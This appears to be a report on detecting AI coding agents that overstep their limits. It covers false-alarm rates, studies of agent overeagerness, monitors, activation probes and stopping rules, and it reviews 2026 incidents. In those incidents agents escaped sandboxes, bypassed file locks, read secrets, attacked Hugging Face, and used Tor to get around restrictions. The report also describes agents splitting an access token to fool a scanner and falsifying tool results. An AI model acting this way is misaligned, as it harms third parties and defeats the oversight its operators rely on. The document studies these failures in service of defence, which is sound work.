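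In an example from Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* (2026), OpenAI's Codex was trying to download an installer from the official Python website. Sophos' security software blocked the Windows tool that Codex used, so Codex tried variations and then switched to another tool, which the software also blocked. Sophos writes that such switching distinguishes an active attacker from a simple script, but that harmless agents now do it routinely.

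Repeated attempts are a stronger warning sign when the agent has read a rule against them. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) cut 100 real coding sessions off partway and had three models continue them, while another AI model simulated the user and the command results. In one scenario, the agent had to edit a file that turned out to be read-only. With no rule about such files, the models got around the lock in 87 to 94 of 100 runs, and Kimi K3 tried six methods in one run.

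Lim and Neo then added a project rule against editing read-only files or changing their permissions. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro completely stopped bypassing the lock, while Kimi K3 still bypassed it in 13 of 100 runs. Without the rule, an alarm on changed file permissions would have gone off constantly, mostly for agents trying to repair what looked like a fault. The rule would have made alarms rare and nearly always the result of a real breach.

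### Anthropic's scan of 481 million transcripts

Anthropic's search for more cases like its four incidents is another example of the same arithmetic. The search covered 481 million transcripts from cybersecurity tests, other evaluations, training runs and agents working under other agents. The first stage flagged 9.2 million of them (1.9%) for signs such as public internet addresses. Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents again, but nothing else as severe.

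The four incidents involved seven runs, so the first stage flagged about 1.3 million transcripts for every run that serious. People would have needed about 770,000 hours to read all the flagged transcripts at five minutes each, or more than 400 years of full-time work. A broad filter was practical only because an AI model could do the second stage.

Seven in 9.2 million is not the precision of any warning sign covered so far, because Anthropic searched for internet access rather than for precursors. Internet access made these break-ins possible, but many agents have it and do nothing wrong. Anthropic also reported only whether it had found anything as severe as the known incidents, so the flagged transcripts may contain milder oversteps.

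Finding the four known incidents again does not establish how many unknown ones a scan would miss. Anthropic's first, smaller search missed the fourth incident because it left out a set of transcripts from agents that also had internet access, so even the best possible sign would not have caught it.

At OpenAI, alarms on internal coding agents have been much rarer. According to SecurityBrief, the company monitored tens of millions of runs over five months and got about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity and none of the highest. That is fewer than 1 in 10,000 runs, and many of the alerts came from staff deliberately provoking bad behaviour. The rate is probably low partly because the monitor flags only misbehaviour itself. A monitor for the milder behaviour that comes before it would flag far more runs.

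### What ordinary coding agents set off

An operator would ideally know how often harmless agents list environment variables (settings that often include credentials), read credential files or scan for open network ports. Published rates per run are hard to find, but security companies have reported which of their alarms AI agents trigger.

Over seven days in June 2026, Sophos recorded which of its rules, written to catch human attackers, blocked coding agents on its customers' Windows machines. By number of machines affected, 56.2% of the blocks were for credential access and 28.8% for running suspicious code. The most common credential rule detects programs that decrypt login data saved in a web browser, which a popular add-on does to let agents control a browser. Sophos considers the example it gives almost certainly harmless but still thinks its software was right to block it.

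These percentages are shares of alarms, not of runs. They could be the same for a thousand agents or ten million, so they can't replace the 5% in the worked example. They do suggest that harmless agents often set off the alarm for credential access, even though it is one of the more specific warning signs.

Elastic, another security company, has a rule that records the programs AI tools start. On one Mac, it recorded routine version-control commands and a command that printed Claude Code's own login token from the system's password store. Claude Code is supposed to run that last command, even though it looks like theft.

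On 23 July 2026, an agent on the same machine logged in to a web address that exposed a service running on a local computer, then installed a component to keep such a connection open. Elastic recommends judging alerts by the session around them, but even after reconstructing this whole session, it could not tell whether someone was managing their own dashboard or doing something worse.

Experiments do give rates per run. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents harmless requests in 500 test scenarios, for about 7,500 runs. In three products that let the agent proceed on its own, agents went beyond the request in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the product and model. In OpenHands, which stops to ask before continuing, the range was 0.2% to 4.5%. The rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% across products, so a false-alarm rate measured in one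 product could be wrong by a factor of 25 in another.

Qu and colleagues count reading a sensitive location, such as a folder of login keys, as an overstep even if the agent does nothing with what it reads. A monitor looking for precursors would treat the same event as a warning. Their rates are also higher than ordinary work would produce, because every scenario contains a trap, and they kept only scenarios in which a scripted reckless agent set off more traps than a scripted cautious one. *SNARE* (2026) adapted its scenarios to draw out overstepping and found it in 19.51% of harmless tasks.

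Lim and Neo's runs are closer to ordinary work because each began with a real session. In their credential scenario, the service rejected the agent's own login, and a colleague's valid credential was in a nearby file. The models used the colleague's credential in 1 to 6 of 100 runs. The rate must be somewhat higher among agents that saw the credential, since some never ran a command that would have revealed it.

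Counting only runs where the agent has met an obstacle may therefore be a simple way to improve precision. If 3% of those runs lead to an attempt, a sign with 90% sensitivity and a 5% false-alarm rate has a precision of 36%. The real gain would be smaller, because stuck agents that stay within their limits also search more. If 30% of those agents show the sign, precision falls to about 8%, which is still more than 40 times the precision in the original example.

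A low error rate per tool call can also mean false alarms in many sessions. *SWE-chat*, a public collection of real coding sessions, contains about 355,000 tool calls in 6,000 sessions, an average of about 59 per session. If a check wrongly blocked 0.4% of calls and the errors were independent, about 21% of sessions of that length would have at least one wrong block. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions include a block at Gusto, a company that uses Anthropic's automatic check. Some of those blocks will have been correct, and wrong ones probably cluster in the same sessions.

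In a widely used commercial product, a sign that appears in a small percentage of sessions can still raise many alarms. Liu, Qiu and colleagues, in *Agentic Coding in the Wild*, analysed a sample of 13 million GitHub Copilot sessions from June 2026. A sign that appeared in 5% of them would have raised 650,000 alarms.

### Predicting a violation from the steps before it

Most monitors judge one action at a time. In *SafetyDrift*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) tried to predict violations from the run so far. At each step, their monitor assigns the agent one of five risk levels, from safe to violated. The level depends on the most sensitive data the agent has read, the most powerful kind of tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone.

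The researchers used 285 simulated runs to estimate how likely an agent was to move from one level to another at the next step. These probabilities define a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one. They fitted a separate chain for each of four types of task. The monitor raises an alarm when the chance of a violation within the next few steps passes a threshold.

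In 72 further runs, the monitor caught 36 of 38 violations (94.7%), an average of 3.7 steps ahead, and raised false alarms in 4 of 34 safe runs (11.8%). A language model that judged each step separately caught 52.6% of violations, with a false-alarm rate of 38.2%. Showing that model the three most recent steps raised its detection rate to 57.9% but also raised its false-alarm rate to 47.1%, so giving a monitor more of the sequence does not necessarily improve its judgement.

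The monitor's results look less impressive next to the number of violations in each type of task:

| Type of task | Runs | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Research and communication | 100 | 100 |
| Data handling | 100 | 80 |
| System administration | 90 | 4 |
| Code debugging | 67 | 2 |

Raising an alarm on every run of the first two types, and on no others, would have caught 180 of the 186 violations (97%), with false alarms in 20 of the 171 safe runs (12%). This rule performs almost as well as the monitor without using any information about what the agent did. Dhodapkar and Pishori did not compare their monitor with this rule, so most of the monitor's success may come from knowing the type of task.

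More than half the test runs contained a violation, which made high precision easy to achieve. If only 10 in 100,000 runs contained one (an invented base rate), the same detection and false-alarm rates would produce about 9 true alarms and 11,800 false ones, a precision of 0.08%.

Most of the violations also differed from privilege escalation, because an agent usually reached the "violated" level by reading sensitive data and then sending something over the network. The monitor did not check what the agent sent, so an agent that had removed the personal details could still count as a violator. The two technical task types, which are closest to the coding work in most of the 2026 escalations, produced only six violations.

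*ProbGuard* (2025) uses a similar method. It uses past runs to estimate how likely a new run is to stay safe, and intervenes when that probability drops too low. Its tests used autonomous driving and embodied agents, which act in a physical or simulated space, so they can't show how well it would work on credential searches.

Another approach has a model predict the consequences of an action before the agent takes it. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this with seven models in two environments in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*. Safety predictions became considerably less reliable as the models predicted further ahead, which is a serious problem for early warning. Giving the predictions a larger role did not steadily make agents safer, and it sometimes made them complete fewer tasks.

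Agents could also remain safer when the researchers corrupted the predictions. This kind of guardrail can therefore reduce violations without predicting them well, perhaps because it makes the agent consider risks at all. To find out whether a warning sign predicts anything, researchers have to compare the predictions with what happened, not only count the remaining violations.

### The data that would settle the false-alarm rate

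Incident reports can't provide a false-alarm rate because each one starts from an escalation, just as the insider studies started from known offenders. Even if ten reports all described a credential search, they wouldn't show how often harmless agents search for credentials.

A trustworthy false alarm rate requires a random sample of ordinary runs, with the signs defined before anyone reads them. Someone also has to check every run in the sample for an escalation attempt, including runs that showed no sign, or missed attempts will be counted as harmless. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) covers 20,574 real sessions but counts a problem only when the developer objected to it, so its figures would leave out an agent that quietly read a password file and finished its job.

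The false-alarm rate is easier to measure than sensitivity, the share of escalation attempts that the signs precede. With the 6,000 sessions in *SWE-chat*, researchers could estimate a false-alarm rate of 5% to within about half a percentage point (at 95% confidence, assuming independent sessions). But if only 1 run in 10,000 leads to an escalation attempt, those sessions would more likely than not contain no attempts, and researchers could not measure sensitivity.

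Measuring a sensitivity of 90% to within five percentage points takes about 140 attempts. At that base rate, an operator would need to check roughly 1.4 million runs to find that many, about a tenth of the sessions in the Copilot sample. Experiments could provide some of the attempts sooner, provided the agents used the same model, product and kind of task as the harmless runs. The operator would have to measure again after changing any of these, because Claude Code's rate of oversteps rose from 0% to 17.1% when Qu and colleagues removed one block of text about what the user had authorised.

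## Which monitoring has caught the signs, and did anyone act in time?

In 2026, monitoring at both OpenAI and AISI detected the agents' behaviour only after they had begun to overstep their limits. AISI's staff stopped the runs within an hour of the first alarm. OpenAI's staff had three warnings before the Hugging Face break-in, and each time the agents kept running or soon started again.

### What OpenAI's staff knew

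| Date | What staff learned | What they did | Time before the first Hugging Face data |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | OpenAI reports no action | About 45 days |
| 27 June | A security tool detected a port sweep, and responders traced it to agents taking ExploitGym | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop | About 14 days |
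| 5 July | After the package store crashed, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it | They took the store offline, rebuilt it and blocked the flaw | 5 days 9 hours |

OpenAI doesn't say which team made the May observation or whether that team told security staff. Agents first reached the internet through the package store around the time of that observation, so somebody at the company noticed an escalation almost as it happened, more than six weeks before the break-in.

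In a port sweep, a program tries many network ports to find services that accept connections. The responders correctly traced the June sweep to ExploitGym. They also found that the agents were using the package store to exchange messages and to reach other machines. OpenAI gives no reason for the advice to let the run continue. One likely explanation is that a hacking test is supposed to produce hacking, so a port sweep could look like a sign that the test was going well.

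The responders apparently missed something more serious, the two administrator accounts that agents had created on the store the previous evening. OpenAI reports finding an unauthorised account only on 5 July. Stopping the run on 27 June would also have prevented the agents from running their own commands on the store, which they first did on 29 June.

The responders treated the takeover as a software flaw, which OpenAI reported to JFrog, the store's maker, on 6 July. Cybersecurity tests resumed the next day with the same model and many of the same unsolvable tasks. By early on 8 July, agents were back on the internet.

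Responders had identified the message board more than a week before the tests resumed, but the leaders in charge of incident response still did not know about it or understand why it mattered when testing restarted. OpenAI does not describe the kind of reluctance to report that keeps the coworkers of human insiders quiet.

OpenAI learned of the break-in from Hugging Face, which announced an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. OpenAI's security tool raised an alarm about its agents at 12:03 on 19 July, more than eight days after they first took data from Hugging Face. The alarm was about unusual account activity on OpenAI's own systems, and nobody connected it with Hugging Face until 20 July.

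Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours after a monitor raised the alarm. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. They also gained root access on a machine that hosted the package store and created another administrator account.

### Network alarms

The alarms at OpenAI came from tools that monitor machines and networks. These tools tend to detect side effects, such as a crashed server or unusual traffic, which may appear long after the agent first oversteps its limits.

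AISI's alarm was also late. The agents' out-of-scope behaviour began on 25 July, but AISI's security monitoring didn't flag it until the morning of 28 July, when it detected data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff started reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, found that it had submitted malicious code to a public project, and ended all the runs within an hour.

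The agent was using Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub. Without those restrictions, the alarm might have come even later, because AISI had deliberately allowed ordinary internet access. General monitoring raised the alarm, as AISI had not built any live monitoring for this test. AISI credits human vigilance, including that of the maintainer who refused the code, with preventing a worse outcome.

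### Review of tool calls by a second model

A second model that reviews tool calls before they run can prevent an overstep. Anthropic tested two of its monitors on three of the incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems. One, the automatic check on Claude Code, reads the agent's actions but not its reasoning. The other, an offline monitor, reads both, but only after the run.

| Incident | Actions the automatic check would have blocked | Actions the offline monitor flagged |
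|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 publishes a malicious package | 66% | About 1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 attacks a real company | 55% | About 50% during the attack |
| The internal research model breaks into a neighbouring machine | 7% | Anthropic gives no share, but the monitor would have flagged the incident |

Each monitor did badly on one incident that the other caught. Anthropic thinks the automatic check let most of the research model's actions through because the run looked like an ordinary hacking exercise, which the check was instructed to allow.

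Blocking even 7% of the actions might have been enough to end that run. It lasted more than 1,200 actions, so the check would have blocked over 80, and Claude Code returns control to the user after 20 blocks in a session. Returning control would have helped only if a person was available, and the agent might have changed course after the first few blocks.

OpenAI has a similar reviewer in Codex but did not use it in the ExploitGym runs. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript it tested. OpenAI doesn't say how many transcripts it tested, when in each run the first flag would have come, or how often the reviewer flags harmless runs.

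Monitoring that judges actions one at a time can be evaded. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner detected an access token in the model's first attempt and blocked it. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and reassembled them while its program was running, so the scanner never detected the whole token. The model wrote, in both its reasoning and its comments to the user, that it was doing this to get past the scanner.

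Falsified tool results, like those in about 7% of the Hugging Face transcripts, can also mislead a reviewer. Wijk and colleagues report that agents eventually found a way to appear to run one command while running another. An agent had to set this up in visible steps that a reviewer could catch, but anything shown after that point might be false.

OpenAI, by contrast, writes that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. The two accounts conflict unless the monitors use a different record from the one OpenAI gave the investigators, and neither report explains whether they do.

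Anthropic has since built a stricter monitor for its tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier that watches for an agent aggressively probing its sandbox, trying to escape, or unexpectedly reaching the internet. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

Anthropic reports that these live blocking monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in its incidents, but it publishes no detection or false-alarm rates. It built the monitors after the incidents, with that behaviour in mind, so this is weaker evidence than catching a new kind of overstep would be.

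### Chain-of-thought monitors

A monitor that reads the chain of thought can, in principle, raise an alert earliest. OpenAI says the system it now runs would have caught the first relevant activity and paged its security team more than a day before the break-in. By that account, the team would have been paged before 04:38 on 10 July, at least five hours before an agent found the Hugging Face tokens and posted them for others to use. If staff had then stopped the tests promptly, they could have prevented the theft.

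The claim is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents were inclined to falsify the record of their actions but not their reasoning. One agent's reasoning included a question about whether that reasoning was logged.

However, OpenAI made this claim after studying the incident. It doesn't say exactly when the system would have paged staff or how many other pages the system would have sent that week. If the page had been one of hundreds, staff might have dismissed it. Staff did get a real alarm on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, but they let the run continue.

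Mythos 5's reasoning misled Anthropic's offline monitor, which relied on the model's claim to be in a simulation and classified the attack as permitted. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and showed the monitor only the instructions, tool calls and results, the share of actions it flagged rose from about 1% to about 50%.

Mythos 5 published its package about 1,400 actions into its run, so even one per cent of the run is at least 14 actions. Nevertheless, Anthropic judges that the monitor would probably have missed the incident. Sending every run with at least one flag to a person for review might have caught it, but would also have produced many more false alarms.

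The internal research model's reasoning, by contrast, helped the monitor, which would probably have missed the incident if the model had not noticed the harm and written about it. The model began attacking its neighbours at action 764 and recognised a real company at action 1,238, so the useful flags probably came hundreds of actions too late to prevent the break-in.

These results favour running two monitors, one that sees the reasoning and one that doesn't, and raising an alarm if either fires. But the false alarms of the two monitors add up.

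Chain-of-thought monitoring can also become less reliable if training rewards or penalises the chain of thought, because the model may learn to hide its actual reasoning. In spring 2026, Anthropic discovered that several misconfigurations had caused it to accidentally train on the chain of thought in a fraction of its runs. It has since added technical safeguards to make this less likely.

### Probes of a model's internal activity

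An activation probe is a small classifier that takes as input the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. It can work even when the agent writes nothing revealing, and it takes far less compute than running a second large model. Only someone who runs the model can use a probe, because it needs access to those numbers.

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 163,016 transcripts labelled by whether the model had said something it had reason to believe was false. They tested the probes on agents given an ordinary task and, in some runs, secret instructions to carry out a harmful side task. After each tool call, they inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probes' scores for the answers "Yes" and "No".

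The researchers measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a monitor scores a randomly chosen harmful step higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing would give an AUROC of 50%.

| Test | Best probe | Best text monitor that saw only actions |
|---|---|---|
| SHADE-Arena (700 runs) | 98.7% | 97.7% |
| BashArena (3,140 runs) | 98.0% | 97.6% |

The probes' lead is small, and the comparison left out text monitors that read the agents' reasoning, though those might have done best. In a separate test, two models denied having the same hidden goal, but only one was lying. After the researchers removed the reasoning, the transcripts looked alike, so a monitor that reads only text could not tell which model was lying. A probe still caught 94% of the lies, with a false-alarm rate of 3%.

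These numbers measure detection rather than early warning. Hollinsworth and colleagues counted every step before the side task began as harmless, so an early alarm would have counted against the probe. In the example run they show, the probe's score crosses the alarm threshold just as the side task starts.

The threshold was set so that 1% of harmless steps would exceed it. If errors were independent, a harmless run of 100 steps would have a 63% chance of at least one false alarm. An operator would therefore need a higher threshold or a second check.

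The probes may also be less suited to overeager agents. They are meant to detect when a model knows its answer is false, but an agent that has persuaded itself that an attack is part of the exercise might sincerely answer that it did only what the user asked. The probes would be better suited to the ExploitGym agents that described their own actions as out of scope.

Anthropic came closer to a field test by running the actions from its three incidents through what it calls probe classifiers, part of its protection against customers who want help with hacking. Each classifier flagged more than 40% of the turns in every transcript, including many before the model reached the internet.

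The full classifiers fired early, within the first 7,000 tokens, while the agents were still reading their instructions. But the agents' assigned task was to hack something, so nobody could have used the alerts to tell which exercise was about to go wrong. Anthropic leaves the full classifiers off in cybersecurity tests because they would interrupt almost everything.

### Monitors that were not watching

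Many of the 2026 failures happened because existing monitors did not cover the right runs. OpenAI had mostly applied its chain-of-thought monitoring to internal coding agents and much less to research workloads such as ExploitGym.

During limited internal use at OpenAI, a model built to work for long periods spent an hour finding a vulnerability in its sandbox, broke out, and posted its results publicly on GitHub, although it had been told to post them only on Slack. After incidents like this one, OpenAI paused the model and built a monitor that follows the whole run, alerts the user and can pause the session.

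OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier misbehaviour with the new safeguards in place. It caught considerably more than before and judged everything the safeguards missed to be low severity. It restored limited access several weeks before publishing this account on 20 July. So OpenAI was already using such a monitor elsewhere at about the time its ExploitGym agents were attacking Hugging Face without one.

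Anthropic had a similar gap. It monitored some high-risk tests in real time, but for most it only ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. Technical faults can also leave gaps that are hard to notice. Charnock and colleagues describe a three-week trial in which a METR employee tested Anthropic's internal monitoring from inside the company. Changing one setting made the system misclassify an agent's traffic, so that traffic was much less likely to be monitored.

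### Rules for stopping a run

With its new rules, OpenAI is trying to rely less on the kind of judgement that failed on 27 June. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor finding concerning behaviour. The most severe alerts, such as those for crossing a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour. If staff can't conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI is also building a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers a page.

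On 27 June, staff could let the run continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, they would have had to show that the alarm was false, which they could not have done because they had already confirmed that the agents were misusing the store.

On 19 July, the rule would have led to a pause by 13:03, an hour and forty minutes before the agents read the 956 secrets, even if staff had taken the full thirty minutes allowed for the notification and the full thirty for the check. This assumes that OpenAI would have rated the alarm as severe and that the pause would have worked immediately.

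How staff rate an alarm is therefore crucial. OpenAI is writing a list of triggers that require escalation, with a set response for each level of severity. The triggers include attempts to get around a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents or between runs, and getting past another company's security controls. The coordination trigger would have applied to the message board in May, when the agents' notes each looked harmless on their own. OpenAI also plans to specify who can pause a test and who can approve restarting it, which might have made a difference on 7 July.

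A rule like this still fails if staff dismiss alarms too quickly. At Anthropic, reviewers wrongly dismissed some automated flags on training environments as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have. The company is tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag. Charnock and colleagues recommend that outside evaluators check how a developer handles its alarms, as well as whether its monitors work.

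Anthropic's classifier avoids the delay by stopping the task before a person looks at it. The company now asks outside testers to do the same when an agent leaves the permitted scope while they are running its unreleased models without the usual cybersecurity safeguards. AISI is also introducing monitoring that can flag or block such actions during a test.

### What a needless stop costs

OpenAI said the Hugging Face incident caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", as quoted by Charnock and colleagues. Axios reports that OpenAI delayed the release of its Astra model while it reconsidered its safety practices. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) adds that OpenAI committed to a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Anthropic paused its higher-risk reinforcement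 learning for several weeks.

As a rough calculation, suppose a needless pause loses one hour of work and a missed escalation loses two weeks, or 336 hours. Pausing on every alarm is then worthwhile if more than about 0.3% of alarms (1 in 337) are real. In the earlier invented example, just under 0.2% of alarms based on a single sign were real, which is too few to justify pausing, but requiring two independent signs raised the share to 3%, well above the threshold.

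The threshold depends heavily on how often an escalation attempt turns into a serious incident. If only one attempt in 20 would set the developer back two weeks, about 6% of alarms would have to be real. These figures include only the developer's lost time. Including the harm done to Hugging Face, which had no say in the decision, would lower the threshold again.

Frequent needless stops can also make staff careless about alarms, as happened to Anthropic's testers after dozens of approval requests. OpenAI deliberately made the first version of its whole-run monitor cautious and has since been adjusting it to interrupt people less.

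The amount of work lost to a false alarm also depends on how the monitor stops the agent. OpenAI's monitor pauses the session and the user can resume it, so the loss may be a few minutes. Anthropic's classifier ends the task. The runs in Anthropic's own incidents lasted between 10 and 34 hours, and a false alarm near the end of a 34-hour run could waste more than a day's work.
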